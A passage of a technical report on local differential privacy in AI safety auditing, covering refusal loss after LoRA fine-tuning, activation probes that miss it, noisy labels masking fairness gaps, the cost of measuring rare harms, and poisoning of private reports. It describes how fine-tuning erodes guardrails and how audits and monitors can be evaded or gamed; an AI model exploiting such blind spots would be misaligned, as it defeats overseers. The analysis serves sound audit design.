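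The type of training data strongly affected how often refusal weakened. Each of the seven main models was trained with LoRA three times on each dataset, giving 21 versions per dataset. Among the instruction datasets, Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 versions, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca in 15. The mathematics problems weakened refusal in only one of the seven models, and the medical exam questions in none. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* that safeguards weaken more when the new data resemble the data originally used to train the model to be safe. An operator that collects preferences about safe answers would be using data of that kind.

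Cao and colleagues also checked whether the models' internal activations still differed between harmful and harmless requests. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last word of the request, it separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions. Just before the answer began, the activations for harmful requests had moved towards those for harmless ones, and the shift was larger in versions that complied more often. An auditor who looked only at the activations for the request could conclude that the safeguards were intact even if the model complied with most harmful requests.

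These results are the baseline that a study of private training needs. If an operator fine-tunes a safe model on noisy data and it stops refusing harmful requests, the cause may be the fine-tuning rather than the noise. A fair comparison needs a second model, trained in the same way on the same data without noise. It also needs several runs of each model, because results vary by chance. When Cao and colleagues ran the same training with three random seeds, the rate of harmful compliance typically varied by 5 percentage points, and in one case by 26.

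No published study appears to have made this comparison for local noise, or even to have measured refusal of harmful requests after locally private training. The model could refuse less often, because flipped preference labels would make some of the training data favour harmful answers. But if noisy labels lead to smaller score differences, as they do when training ignores the noise, the model may change less from its starting version and keep more of its original refusals.

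Several recent papers study related questions:

- Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, apply randomized response to answers from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. They treat alignment as predicting people's ratings.
- *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) examines whether models give correct facts after private training. It uses VaultGemma and a six-billion-parameter model with private fine-tuning.
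- *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) adds examples that teach a model to protect private information, which is different from adding noise. The more of these examples a model with 270 million parameters received, the less accurately it preferred harmless answers. A model with two billion parameters did not show this steady decline.
- *FedMentor* (2025), a system for training mental-health models across several clients, includes among its measures of safety the share of responses below a toxicity threshold. A polite and detailed answer about a lethal dose could pass that test.

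### Measuring a gap with noisy group labels

An auditor who wants to know how the assistant treats real groups of owners needs more than written prompts. Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses 30% of harmless medical questions from older owners and 20% of those from younger owners, a gap of 10 percentage points. The auditor has one question from each owner and knows exactly which ones the assistant refused. Age is private, so each phone reports its owner's age group through randomized response at ε = 1.

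If the two groups are the same size, 73.1% of the people reported as older really are older. The refusal rate among everyone reported as older is 0.731 × 30% + 0.269 × 20%, or 27.3%. The rate among people reported as younger is 22.7%, so the true gap of 10 points appears to be only 4.6 points. A rule that flags gaps above 5 points would miss it.

The gap shrinks much more when one group is small. If only 5% of 10,000 owners are older, about 366 of those 500 people are reported as older, but so are about 2,555 of the 9,500 younger owners. Only one in eight people reported as older is actually older. The refusal rates are 21.3% for people reported as older and 20.2% for the rest, so the 10-point gap appears as about 1.1 points.

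The general formula uses m for the true share of the smaller group and q for the share of reports that name it:

measured gap = true gap × (2p − 1) · m(1 − m) / (q(1 − q)), where q = mp + (1 − m)(1 − p).

An auditor who knows p can correct for this effect by multiplying the measured gap by a factor that recovers the true gap on average. The factor is 2.2 when the groups are the same size and 9.4 when the smaller group is 5% of owners. Multiplying also enlarges the random error, as the table shows for 10,000 owners.

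| Share of older owners | Measured gap | Correction factor | Standard error with true labels | Standard error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.6 points | 2.2 | 0.9 points | 1.9 points |
| 5% | 1.1 points | 9.4 | 2.1 points | 8.4 points |

The auditor can still detect the gap easily when the groups are equal in size. With a 5% minority, the corrected estimate averages 10 points but has a standard error of 8.4, so the auditor could not rule out equal treatment. For the gap to equal two standard errors, the auditor would need about 28,000 owners, compared with about 1,750 if the labels were true. These figures assume the auditor knows the size of the minority from another source, such as a census. Estimating it from the same noisy reports adds error.

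A larger ε helps, but less than it does for a simple yes/no question. At ε = 4, phones misreport the age group of only 1.8% of owners, yet the 10-point gap appears as 7.4 points when the older group is 5% of owners. The younger group is so large that 1.8% of it makes up about a quarter of the people reported as older.

If the auditor reuses the same noisy labels to test each new version of the assistant, the same people are in the wrong groups each time, so averaging the results does not remove the error this causes.

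The correction also requires that, within each true age group, the assistant refuse people whose phones flipped the label as often as people whose phones did not. This fails if the assistant receives the noisy label. In an extreme case, it might refuse everyone reported as older and nobody reported as younger. With groups of equal size, the measured gap would be 100 points but the true gap only 46, because many people are reported in the wrong group. Applying the correction would give an impossible gap of 216 points.

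The task is even harder if the refusal is private and only the phone knows about it. Suppose the groups are equal in size and each phone has a total budget of ε = 1. If the phone splits the budget between age group and refusal, with 0.5 for each, the noise in the two answers shrinks the measured gap from 10 points to 0.6. If the phone treats the pair as one answer with four possible values, it reports the true pair 47.5% of the time, and the measured gap is 3.0 points. Splitting the budget would require about 25 times as many owners for the same precision. The operator has to choose a method before collection, so it needs to know by then which groups an auditor will want to compare.

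### Whether local noise makes a model fairer

Noise on group labels also affects models trained on them. In *(Local) Differential Privacy has NO Disparate Impact on Fairness*, Arcolezi, Makhlouf and Palamidessi (2023) found that this noise made classifiers slightly fairer. They tested seven local methods on three datasets, adding noise to four sensitive attributes, such as sex, race and age, but not to the other features or the outcomes to be predicted. They tested the classifiers on true records, so noise in the test data cannot explain the improvement.

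On Adult, a dataset for predicting income, the classifier without noise predicted a high income for women 0.44 times as often as for men. At ε = 0.25, the ratio rose to about 0.48, and accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Some of the classifier's predictions depend directly on sex, and adding noise to that attribute makes the attribute less useful to the classifier.

One measure got worse with noise. On a dataset about public health insurance, the classifier was already 17 percentage points more accurate for people with disabilities than for others, and the difference grew to about 30 points with noise.

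*A Systematic and Formal Study of the Impact of Local Differential Privacy on Fairness* (Makhlouf, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2024) explains when such changes occur. It studies a simplified classifier that predicts whichever outcome was more common in the training data among people with the same features and group label. Noise on the group label mixes the two groups, so one group's data also influences the predictions for the other.

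Suppose a bank trains such a classifier on its past loan decisions. Half of the applicants belong to group A and half to group B. In group A, 30% of applicants have a steady income, compared with 80% in group B. Among applicants with a steady income, the bank approved 90% in group A and 40% in group B. It rejected everyone without a steady income.

Of every 100 applicants, 15 are from group A and have a steady income, and the bank approved 12 more of them than it rejected. Another 40 are from group B and have a steady income, and the bank rejected 8 more of them than it approved. Without noise, the classifier therefore approves these applicants from group A and rejects those from group B. Overall, it approves 30% of group A and nobody in group B.

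With noise, approvals minus rejections among people with a steady income who are reported as group B equal −8p + 12(1 − p). At ε = 1 this is −2.6, so the classifier stays the same. At ε = 0.3 it is +0.5, and the classifier approves everyone with a steady income, which is 30% of group A and 80% of group B. This changes the approval gap from 30 points in favour of group A to 50 points in favour of group B.

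Whether the new classifier is fairer depends on the measure. It treats people with the same income the same, which the old one did not. Makhlouf, Arcolezi and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, noise can reduce or remove the gap between people with the same features but can never reverse it. The same is true of the overall gap if the features are unrelated to group membership. If they are related, as in the bank example, the overall gap can reverse and even grow. In one of their artificial datasets, a 39-point gap against one group became a 46-point gap against the other.

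On real data, most effects were modest improvements. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the gap between Black and other defendants in predictions of low risk fell from 21 to 15 percentage points. In predictions of who would pass the bar exam, the gap between Black and other candidates fell from 13 to 9 points. Results on a German credit dataset were unstable. The proofs assume that the data never favour one group for some features and the other group for others, and this dataset violates that assumption.

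Differences between groups also depend on which attributes receive noise. Makhlouf, Arcolezi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Multi-dimensional Local Differential Privacy on Fairness*, added noise either to the protected attribute alone or to several sensitive attributes. In one experiment, the gap in favourable predictions fell from 23 points to 15 with noise on the protected attribute alone, and to zero with noise on several attributes. A classifier can often infer a hidden attribute from others, such as sex from marital status and occupation, and noise on those attributes makes the inference harder.

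Makhlouf and colleagues also found that noise could create a gap between groups where the original classifier had almost none. The disadvantaged group usually lost more accuracy when most people had a favourable outcome, and the advantaged group usually lost more when few did. The overall finding that LDP slightly improves fairness therefore applies to particular datasets and measures, and an operator cannot assume that it holds for others.

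### A fairer model or a hidden gap

Some researchers have designed local noise to reduce gaps between groups. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025), in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, prove that randomized response on group labels never increases the gap in outcomes between the groups in a dataset. They also find that, with two groups, this gap is smallest at a given ε when everyone in the larger group reports a random label and members of the smaller group report the truth with probability 1 − e^(−ε)/2, which is 81.6% at ε = 1.

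This mechanism is even less suitable for an auditor than ordinary randomized response. If the smaller group makes up 5% of owners, a true gap of 10 points appears as 0.6 points, compared with 1.1 under randomized response. An auditor who knows the two probabilities can still correct the estimate, but needs about two and a half times as many owners as with randomized response. Raising ε does not solve the problem, because half of the larger group always appears in the wrong group.

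Ghoukasian and Asoodeh also prove that, under certain conditions, classifiers trained on data with a smaller gap between groups make predictions with a smaller gap. One condition is that each group has the same share in both datasets. Their own mechanism breaks this condition, since a 5% minority would make up 52% of the reports. Their experiments, which test the classifiers on true group labels, are therefore better evidence than the theorem. On the bar exam data, the mechanism nearly halved the gap between men and women in favourable predictions. On COMPAS at ε = 1, the racial gap was 24.3 percentage points, compared with 26.8 for a method that adjusts predictions for fairness, and both had an accuracy of 68.1%.

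The researchers could measure these improvements because they had the true labels. An auditor who has only noisy labels may see a smaller gap because the noise changed the model during training or because it put people in the wrong groups during the audit. Suppose the groups are equal in size, ε is 1, and noisy training reduces a model's true gap from 10 points to 8. The auditor's uncorrected results would be as follows.

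| Where the noise enters | True gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 10 points | 10 points |
| Training labels only | 8 points | 8 points |
| Audit labels only | 10 points | 4.6 points |
| Both | 8 points | 3.7 points |

In the last row, the gap seems to have fallen by 6.3 points, but the model's treatment of the groups improved by only 2 points. The auditor can distinguish the apparent improvement from the real one by applying the correction, if the sample is large enough and the model does not use the noisy labels to make predictions.

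Without the correction, equal results across noisy groups guarantee very little. *SF-PATE* (2022), a method for training fair and private models, gives a general bound on how unfair a model can be to the true groups if it is fair to the noisy ones. The bound is the largest possible change in the probability of a group label, divided by the smallest group's share of the data. At ε = 1, that change can be as large as 0.269. With equal groups, the bound allows a model that seems perfectly fair to have a true gap of up to 54 points. With a 5% minority, the bound is 538 points, which rules out nothing because a gap can't exceed 100 points.

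## Estimating how often rare harms occur

Suppose the auditor of the phone assistant wants to estimate the share of owners whose logs contain dangerous advice about doses. As before, a million phones report through randomized response at ε = 1, and the true share is 0.1%, or 1,000 owners.

If no log contained such advice, about 268,900 phones would still report "yes" because of the noise. Each real case raises a phone's chance of reporting "yes" from 26.9% to 73.1%, so 1,000 real cases add about 462 to the expected count. The noise alone typically moves that count by 443.

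As a share of owners, the estimate has a standard error of 0.096 percentage points, almost as large as the 0.1% the auditor is trying to measure, so it would be negative about 15% of the time. If the auditor sets an alarm that would go off by chance in 5% of audits of a harmless assistant, it would go off in only about 27% of audits when there are 1,000 real cases.

### Why rarity raises the cost

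An error of 0.096 points hardly matters when half of all owners are affected, but for a rare harm the auditor needs an error that is small relative to the rate. *PREM* (2025), a paper on central differential privacy, makes the same point about counts of people with rare combinations of attributes. The table shows how many reports reduce the standard error to a tenth of the true rate.

| True rate | Raw reports | Noisy reports at ε = 1 | Multiplier |
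|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 470 | 4.7 |
| 10% | 900 | 10,100 | 11 |
| 1% | 9,900 | 930,000 | 94 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 92 million | 920 |
| 0.01% | 1 million | 9.2 billion | 9,200 |

In the variance formula, the sampling term π(1 − π) shrinks as the harm gets rarer, but the noise term stays at 0.92. Estimating a harm that is ten times rarer therefore requires about ten times as many raw reports but a hundred times as many noisy ones, which is why the number of people needed in the last row exceeds the world's population.

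The sample-size multiplier for common attributes is therefore a poor guide to the multiplier for rare harms. If an operator knew that an audit would need 100,000 raw reports and multiplied by 4.7 to allow for the noise, it would collect 470,000 noisy reports, about 1/200 of the number required.

A larger ε improves the estimate, but rare harms need a much larger one. At ε = 4, a million randomized answers give the same precision as 929,000 true answers for a 50% event, but only about 50,000 for a 0.1% event. For the rarer event, the noise term falls to the size of the sampling term only at about ε = 6.9. At that point, an affected owner is 1,000 times as likely to answer "yes" as anyone else. An observer who knows that one owner in 1,000 is affected would then see about a 50% chance that any owner who answers "yes" is affected. Measuring a rare harm almost as well as with raw data therefore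 exposes the affected owners to real suspicion.

A better mechanism would not avoid this loss of accuracy. *Strict Optimality of Frequency and Distribution Estimation Under Local Differential Privacy* (Pan, 2026) derives the exact minimum worst-case error for estimating frequencies under LDP. With two possible values, that minimum equals the noise term of randomized response. Unaffected phones cause nearly all the false reports, but having them answer "yes" less often would increase the noise. If they answered "yes" only 10% of the time, then at ε = 1 affected phones could answer "yes" at most 27.2% of the time. The two groups would be harder to tell apart, and the noise term would rise from 0.92 to about 3.1.

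Pan's formula also covers phones that report one of several categories. With 100 categories at ε = 1, the best mechanism estimates each share with a standard error of about 0.19 points from a million owners, twice the error for a single yes/no question. That is a modest increase for 100 answers, but the estimates do not help an auditor if the 1,000 harmful cases are spread over dozens of categories. When the list of possible items is very long, protocols often return only the common ones. *Local, Private, Efficient Protocols for Succinct Histograms* (Bassily and Smith, 2015) studies protocols that list the most frequent items and implicitly estimate every other frequency as zero. An auditor who used such a protocol to look for unknown harms would find only the widespread ones.

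Central noise affects estimates of rare events far less than local noise does. Shoham and Ligett (2026), in *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Relative Risk and Odds Ratio*, analyse comparisons of event rates based on noisy counts. In their formula for the variance of the logarithm of the ratio, sampling error in a rare count X contributes about 1/X, and noise of variance σ² contributes about σ²/X². For 1,000 cases, sampling error contributes 0.001. Laplace noise added by a trusted data holder at ε = 1 has a variance of 2, so it contributes only 0.000002.

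Local noise can ruin an estimate that would otherwise be reliable, so it is an exception to Shoham and Ligett's conclusion that privacy does most damage where the estimate was already unreliable without it. If a million true reports included 1,000 cases, the auditor's estimate would have a relative error of about 3%. Adding up a million randomized answers gives a noise variance of about 920,000, which for 1,000 cases is a relative error of about 96% from the noise alone. The noise therefore adds 0.92 to the squared relative error, compared with 0.000002 for central noise.

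### Harms common enough to track

An operator can still use local reports to track harms that affect a larger share of owners, or rarer harms if it has enough users. In the table, each owner sends one report at ε = 1, and a harm is detectable when its rate is at least two standard errors.

| Owners reporting | Lowest detectable rate | Lowest rate measurable to within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.19% | 0.96% |
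| 10 million | 0.061% | 0.30% |
| 100 million | 0.019% | 0.096% |
| 800 million | 0.007% | 0.034% |

Some serious harms are common enough for the largest services to measure within these limits. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. These figures came from production traffic, not from randomized reports. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. With that many reports at ε = 1, the standard error would be 0.0034 percentage points, or about 5% of the 0.07% rate and 2% of the 0.15% rate. An auditor still could not detect a harm that affected 20,000 of those users.

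Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. In 0.076% of conversations, there was severe potential for distorted beliefs, for example because the assistant confirmed a delusion. In 0.048% (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%), there were signs that a user had actually adopted distorted beliefs. With a smaller sample, the noise added by local differential privacy would hide rates this low.

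If each of the 1.5 million conversations had produced one randomized report at ε = 1, the standard error would have been 0.078 percentage points, larger than either rate. The confidence interval around 0.048% would have been about 44 times as wide and would have included zero.

Broader categories are easier to track. Sharma and colleagues found at least a moderate potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. An auditor could estimate that share from 100,000 noisy reports on such conversations, with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. The operator would first have to know which conversations were about these topics, and owners may want to hide that too.

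The auditor can also choose a unit that makes the event more common. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of weekly users. For the same relative error, the number of noisy reports needed grows with the inverse square of the rate, so asking about a user's whole week instead of a single message requires about 1/49 as many reports.

A longer period can have the same effect. Suppose a new random 0.1% of the phone assistant's owners receive dangerous advice each week. After a year, about 5.1% of owners will have received it at least once. If each of a million phones then reports once at ε = 1, the auditor can estimate this share to within about 2% of its value. But the auditor would learn of a failure up to a year late and could not tell when it began. A longer period also does not help if the same 1,000 owners receive the advice every week, because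 the yearly share is then still 0.1%.

### Mistakes in the harm detector

These figures rest on the running example's assumption that the software on the phone classifies every log correctly. OpenAI warns that even small differences in measurement can substantially change the reported rates of rare events, and that any detector catching a useful share of these events will also flag some harmless conversations.

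Suppose 0.1% of logs are harmful, and the phone's software catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless logs. It would flag 0.19% of all logs, and more than half of those would be harmless. Correcting for randomized response would let the auditor accurately estimate the share of logs flagged, 0.19%, but not the share that are harmful, and including more phone owners would not remove this error.

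A reviewer with access to raw logs could read a sample of the flagged conversations and find the mistake. Under LDP, the auditor has to measure the software's error rates on other data, such as conversations that some owners agree to share. A software update that changes those error rates could also look like a change in the assistant's behaviour.

### Sharing the privacy budget with training

The operator usually wants the same owners' data for training. If a total of ε = 1 has to cover both, each phone could use 0.5 for a training message and 0.5 for an audit report. Halving the report's ε multiplies its noise variance by about 4.3. With a million owners, the standard error rises to 0.198 points, twice the rate of the harm, and measuring the rate to within 10% takes about 392 million reports. The split also makes training harder, raising the earlier multiplier for preference labels from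 4.7 to 16.7.

Dividing the owners between the two tasks is usually better than dividing each owner's budget, as it was for the 1,000 unrelated questions. *Decomposition-Based Optimal Bounds for Privacy Amplification via Shuffling* (2025) calls dividing the owners parallel composition. If half of the million owners send training messages and the other half send audit reports, each at ε = 1, the audit's variance only doubles, and its standard error is 0.136 points.

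Whether it is better to divide the privacy budget or the owners depends on ε and on how rare the event is. For a 50% event with a total ε of 8, dividing the budget raises the variance by only about 8%, while dividing the owners doubles it. For a 0.1% event with the same total ε, dividing the budget raises the variance about 15-fold. An operator that chose its method using common attributes could therefore choose the wrong one for a safety audit.

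One drawback of dividing the owners is that the auditor cannot link an owner's harm report to the same owner's training message. The two groups can differ in size. A rare-harm audit may need far more owners than training does, but an operator may be reluctant to give up most of its training data for a single safety statistic.

The training messages record only which of two answers an owner preferred, so an audit cannot use them to tell whether the assistant gave that owner dangerous advice last week. Reusing them would, however, cause no further privacy loss, as in *Privacy for Free* (2025), which combines reports that users have already sent to several services.

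### Monitoring over time

Weekly audit reports at ε = 1 add up to ε = 52 over a year. If the yearly total has to stay at 1, each weekly report can use only about 0.019, and a million owners then give a weekly standard error of 5.2 percentage points. Assigning each owner to one random week and using their whole budget then gives about 19,200 reports a week and lowers the weekly standard error to 0.69 percentage points, which is still about seven times the rate of the harm.

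Dividing the privacy budget among weekly reports makes the yearly average less accurate, even though it averages more reports. Its standard error is 0.72 points if every owner reports every week, compared with 0.096 if every owner reports once.

Some systems limit how much owners reveal within a recent period, but not over their whole history. *MTSP-LDP* (2025) guarantees privacy over any w consecutive time steps. It gives more of each window's privacy budget to times when the data vary more, and it answers several kinds of query from the same reports without using more of the budget. An auditor could use such a system to follow a common harm indefinitely, though each owner's total ε would keep growing. It may be less suitable for a rare harm, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% could be too small for the system to detect and adjust to.

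Even a simple check on whether a safety fix worked needs reports from many owners. If a fix halves the rate of a harm from 0.1% to 0.05%, the auditor needs about 29.5 million noisy reports before the fix and the same number after it for the difference to equal two standard errors. With raw reports, 24,000 each time would be enough.

### Measures that depend on rare categories

An auditor may also want to summarize a whole distribution, for example to see whether owners' questions about doses concern a few medicines or many. A common measure is Shannon entropy,

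H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of questions about medicine k. Entropy is zero if every question concerns the same medicine, and it is highest when the questions are spread evenly over all of them. A medicine with a share of 0.1% contributes about 0.007 to the sum, or seven times its share, so rare categories matter more to entropy than to an ordinary average.

Issartel (2026), in *Functional Estimation under Local Differential Privacy*, found how much this sensitivity costs when ε is below 1 and each owner's randomization does not depend on other owners' data. For S categories and n owners, the smallest achievable worst-case squared error is about

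S²/(nε²),

ignoring constants and logarithms, once n is large enough for a useful estimate. Without privacy, it is about 1/n for large samples and does not depend on the number of categories. The number of owners needed before the estimate becomes useful rises from about S to about S²/ε².

With 1,000 medicines and ε = 0.5, that is an increase from about 1,000 owners to 4 million. With 100 million owners, the typical error in the entropy would be about 0.2, compared with 0.0001 from raw data. That is about 1,000 times the error in a simple average at the same ε, which would be about 0.0002.

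Issartel attributes the difference to small probabilities. With raw data, the typical error in a small share p is about √(p/n), which shrinks as p does. Local noise adds an error of about 1/√(nε²) to every share, however small. In the example, this added error is 0.02%, so the auditor could not reliably estimate the share of any medicine mentioned in fewer than one in 5,000 questions. If many medicines are that rare, their combined effect on entropy can be large. A simple method adds Laplace noise to each category and puts the estimated shares into the entropy formula. Issartel proves that this method achieves the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors.

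Other measures of spread avoid this penalty. The sum of the squared shares, Σ pₖ², is the chance that two randomly chosen questions concern the same medicine. Rare medicines contribute almost nothing to it, and the best achievable squared error is about 1/(nε²) regardless of the number of categories. An auditor could use this measure to check whether questions cluster around a few medicines, but it would not help to find a dangerous pattern among rare medicines.

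### A developer who knows what the audit can miss

If a company knows which harms an audit is unlikely to detect, it has an incentive to neglect them. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models this as a game between an auditor and a developer. In the game, a trusted audit service holds the true records and publishes one noisy statistic for each kind of harm. This is central differential privacy, because the service, not the data owners, adds the noise.

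The auditor first announces how it will divide a total ε among the statistics and its capacity for follow-up investigations among the harms. The developer then chooses how much effort to put into reducing each harm. It tries to minimize its exposure to the audit plus the cost of that effort, not the harm to society.

Each harm has an observability score, which is its share of the follow-up capacity multiplied by how informative its statistic is. A statistic scores 0 for informativeness if it detects the harm no more often than it raises a false alarm, and 1 if it always detects it. Burnat and Davidson measure the weakness of an audit by the observability gap,

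gap = Σ (social weight) × (1 − observability score) × (remaining harm).

They note that this is not the expected amount of undetected harm, because the observability score is not a probability.

In one example, three harms each start at a level of 1, but society gives the first a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 1 each. If the auditor treats them equally, the developer reduces each to 0.838. If the auditor instead gives the first harm 60% of the follow-up capacity and 80% of the privacy budget, the developer doubles its effort on that harm and cuts its effort on each of the others by almost three-quarters. The first harm then falls to 0.687, while each of the others falls only to 0.952.

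This change reduces the observability gap by 17% but the weighted harm by only about 5%. Most of the narrowing comes from observing the most important harm better, not from preventing more harm. The unweighted total rises by about 3%.

Burnat and Davidson also propose an algorithm, SPAD, that chooses the auditor's allocation by anticipating the developer's response. In simulations with a total ε of at least 0.5, it reduced the gap by 5–14% compared with equal allocation when all harms had equal social weight, and by 20–44% when the weights differed. With unequal weights, it did 13–20% better than allocating in proportion to the weights. At a total ε of 0.1, the methods performed similarly. The simulations assume that developers respond exactly as the model predicts, and Burnat and Davidson have not tested this on real companies.

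The paper's appendix shows how randomized response could fit into the model, in which case local noise would make rare harms especially easy to neglect. With a million reports at ε = 1 and a 5% false-alarm rate, the informativeness score is almost 1 for a harm that affects 1% of owners, 0.24 for one that affects 0.1% and 0.01 for one that affects 0.01%. Even if the rarest of these harms were fatal and received all of the follow-up capacity, its observability score would still be 0.01.

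An auditor can weaken this incentive by testing the finished model with written prompts, since privacy noise does not limit their precision. For rare mental-health emergencies, OpenAI uses usage data but also tests its models on deliberately difficult conversations before release. These tests can reveal dangerous advice, but the failure rate on difficult prompts does not measure how many owners receive it in ordinary use.

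## Inspecting single records and detecting false reports

Collecting reports from more owners improves the estimate of a rare harm but doesn't make any one owner's message more reliable. An inspector checking whether a particular phone's log contains the dangerous advice has only that phone's noisy message, and LDP by definition limits how much that message can reveal.

### What one message can show

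Under ε-LDP, one message can multiply the inspector's odds by at most e^ε. In the running example, the odds that any one log is harmful start at 1 to 999. At ε = 1, they can rise to at most 2.72 to 999, a probability of 0.27%. At ε = 8, they can rise to at most 2,981 to 999, a probability of about 75%.

Randomized response reaches this limit whenever a phone reports "yes". The table shows the limit and what an inspector would find by following up on every "yes".

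| ε | Highest probability that a log is harmful | Phones reporting "yes" | Harmful logs among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 475,000 | 525 |
| 1 | 0.27% | 269,000 | 731 |
| 4 | 5.2% | 19,000 | 982 |
| 8 | 75% | 1,335 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 96% | 1,045 | 1,000 |

The inspector can be 90% sure that a log is harmful only if ε is at least 9.1. A better analysis of the message cannot lower this figure, because any analysis is post-processing, which cannot weaken the privacy guarantee.

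Designers of privacy systems may choose ε to keep such probabilities low. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (2026) does this for published statistics. In one example, an agency lets an adversary's odds ratio increase at most tenfold if it starts very low, and at most double if it starts at 1. A tenfold limit on a phone's message would mean an ε of 2.3, which would keep an inspector's suspicion of any one log below 1%.

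The limit applies only to what an owner's own message adds, and other people's messages can reveal more. Suppose the reports show that 90% of phones with a certain software version gave the dangerous advice. An inspector who knows that a phone runs this version can be fairly sure that its log contains the advice without seeing its message. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) notes that such general knowledge complicates statements about what an observer can learn. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) counts a breach only if the observer would reach different conclusions depending on whether the person's data was used. An auditor can therefore find a fault that many phones share, but not one that appears in a single log.

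### Removing data, tracing faults and investigating incidents

Suppose the operator uses owners' yes/no reports to find the 1,000 owners with harmful logs and remove them from its training data. At ε = 1, dropping everyone who reported "yes" removes 731 of them, along with about 268,700 owners whose logs are harmless. The harmful share of the data falls from 0.1% to 0.037%, but the operator loses more than a quarter of the dataset.

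A stricter rule discards even more harmless records. Under LDP, a harmless record can escape removal at most e^ε times as often as a harmful one. If the operator catches 90% of harmful records, 10% escape, so at ε = 1 at most 27% of harmless records can escape and the operator must discard at least 73% of them.

The same limit applies to tracing a fault to its source. Suppose a model has learned a false dose, and an investigator knows that exactly one of 1,000 owners supplied it. Each phone uses randomized response to report whether its data contained the false dose. At ε = 1, about 269 phones report "yes", and there is a 27% chance that the source's phone is not among them. At ε = 8, the source's phone almost always reports "yes", and there is about a 70% chance that no other phone does.

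If the operator has kept a record of who sent each message, it can still delete a suspect's message and retrain the model without knowing whether the message was true. Apple's pipeline discards the identifiers needed for this.

An incident investigator may start with much better evidence, such as a hospital report that makes it 50% likely that the assistant gave the advice. As in the smoking survey, a "yes" at ε = 1 raises that probability only to 73%, which is far from proof. The "yes" also doesn't show what the user asked or what the assistant answered.

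An ε small enough to protect the owner therefore prevents all this work by design. A large enough ε allows some of it, but also lets anyone else who holds the messages draw the same conclusions about the owner.

### How a few dishonest owners can outweigh the rest

The same limit protects owners who send false reports. In an ordinary survey, if 1% of respondents lie, they can shift an estimated share by at most one percentage point. *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) showed that dishonest owners can do much more damage under LDP. Each honest message depends only weakly on the owner's data, so the collector has to magnify small differences between messages, which also magnifies the effect of false messages. For the same reason, corrupting preference labels does more damage after the noise is applied than before.

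When the value is yes/no, an honest owner whose true value is "no" adds zero to the estimated count on average. If she bypasses the randomizer and always sends "yes", she adds 1.6 cases to the count at ε = 1, or 10.5 at ε = 0.1.

Rare harms are especially easy to exaggerate or hide with false reports. At ε = 1, if about 630 of the million owners' phones (0.06%) always sent "yes", the 1,000 harmful logs would look like 2,000. If about 1,700 phones (0.17%) always sent "no", the average estimate would fall to zero. As with preference labels, collecting more reports would not reduce these effects if the same percentages of phones sent false reports.

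A better estimator cannot solve this problem. Suppose the true value is "yes" for half of all owners, ε is 0.1, and 1% of phones always send "yes". The collector receives almost the same mix of messages as it would from an honest population in which the true value is "yes" for 60% of owners, so any analysis that is right about one population must be wrong about the other. If 5% of phones always sent "yes", the evenly split population would look like one in which every owner's true value is "yes".

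Cheu and colleagues proved that every one-round ε-LDP protocol for a yes/no value has this weakness. Anyone can process the output of randomized response into the messages of any other such protocol, so a manipulation that works against randomized response also works against the others.

The problem gets worse as the number of possible values, d, grows. Suppose each owner reports which of 1,000 medicines they asked about. The proof divides the medicines at random into two halves of 500. A noisy message makes some medicines more likely than others, but those medicines are usually split about evenly between the halves, so the message reveals very little about which half contains the owner's medicine. The effective privacy budget for that yes/no question is only about ε/√d, or 0.03 at ε = 1.

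Dishonest owners can prevent the collector from learning anything useful about the overall distribution if they make up about 3% of all owners, or about 0.3% at ε = 0.1. These figures ignore constants and a logarithmic factor.

False reports can do less damage to averages of gradients, which operators use to train models. With the best protocols, the possible damage is about 1/ε times the fraction of dishonest owners, up to logarithmic factors, however many parameters the model has.

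Later studies found similar weaknesses in more complicated statistics. In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Range Query Protocols*, Liao, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined queries such as how many owners are between 60 and 80 years old. They found that a fake owner could have five to ten times as much influence on the answer as a normal one, partly because of a routine correction that sets negative estimates to zero and adjusts the rest to add up to 100%. They also designed a detection method that forced attackers to use less effective strategies, but then found a way to evade it.

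Their experiments assume that 5% to 20% of accounts are fake. That is a large share, although they point out that fake accounts cost well under a dollar each. Other papers study how attackers can manipulate rankings (*Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (2025)), counts of connected trios in networks (*Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Triangle Counting Protocols* (2026)) and model training (*On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025)).

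### Protocols that give each owner less influence

Protocols that are equally accurate with honest owners can differ greatly in how well they resist dishonest ones. In a simple design for counting 1,000 medicines, the phone sends one randomized bit for each medicine. Google's RAPPOR used a more elaborate form of this design. A dishonest owner can set all 1,000 bits at will. Cheu and colleagues showed that, with d medicines, this allows about √d times as much total damage as is unavoidable, or about 32 times for 1,000 medicines.

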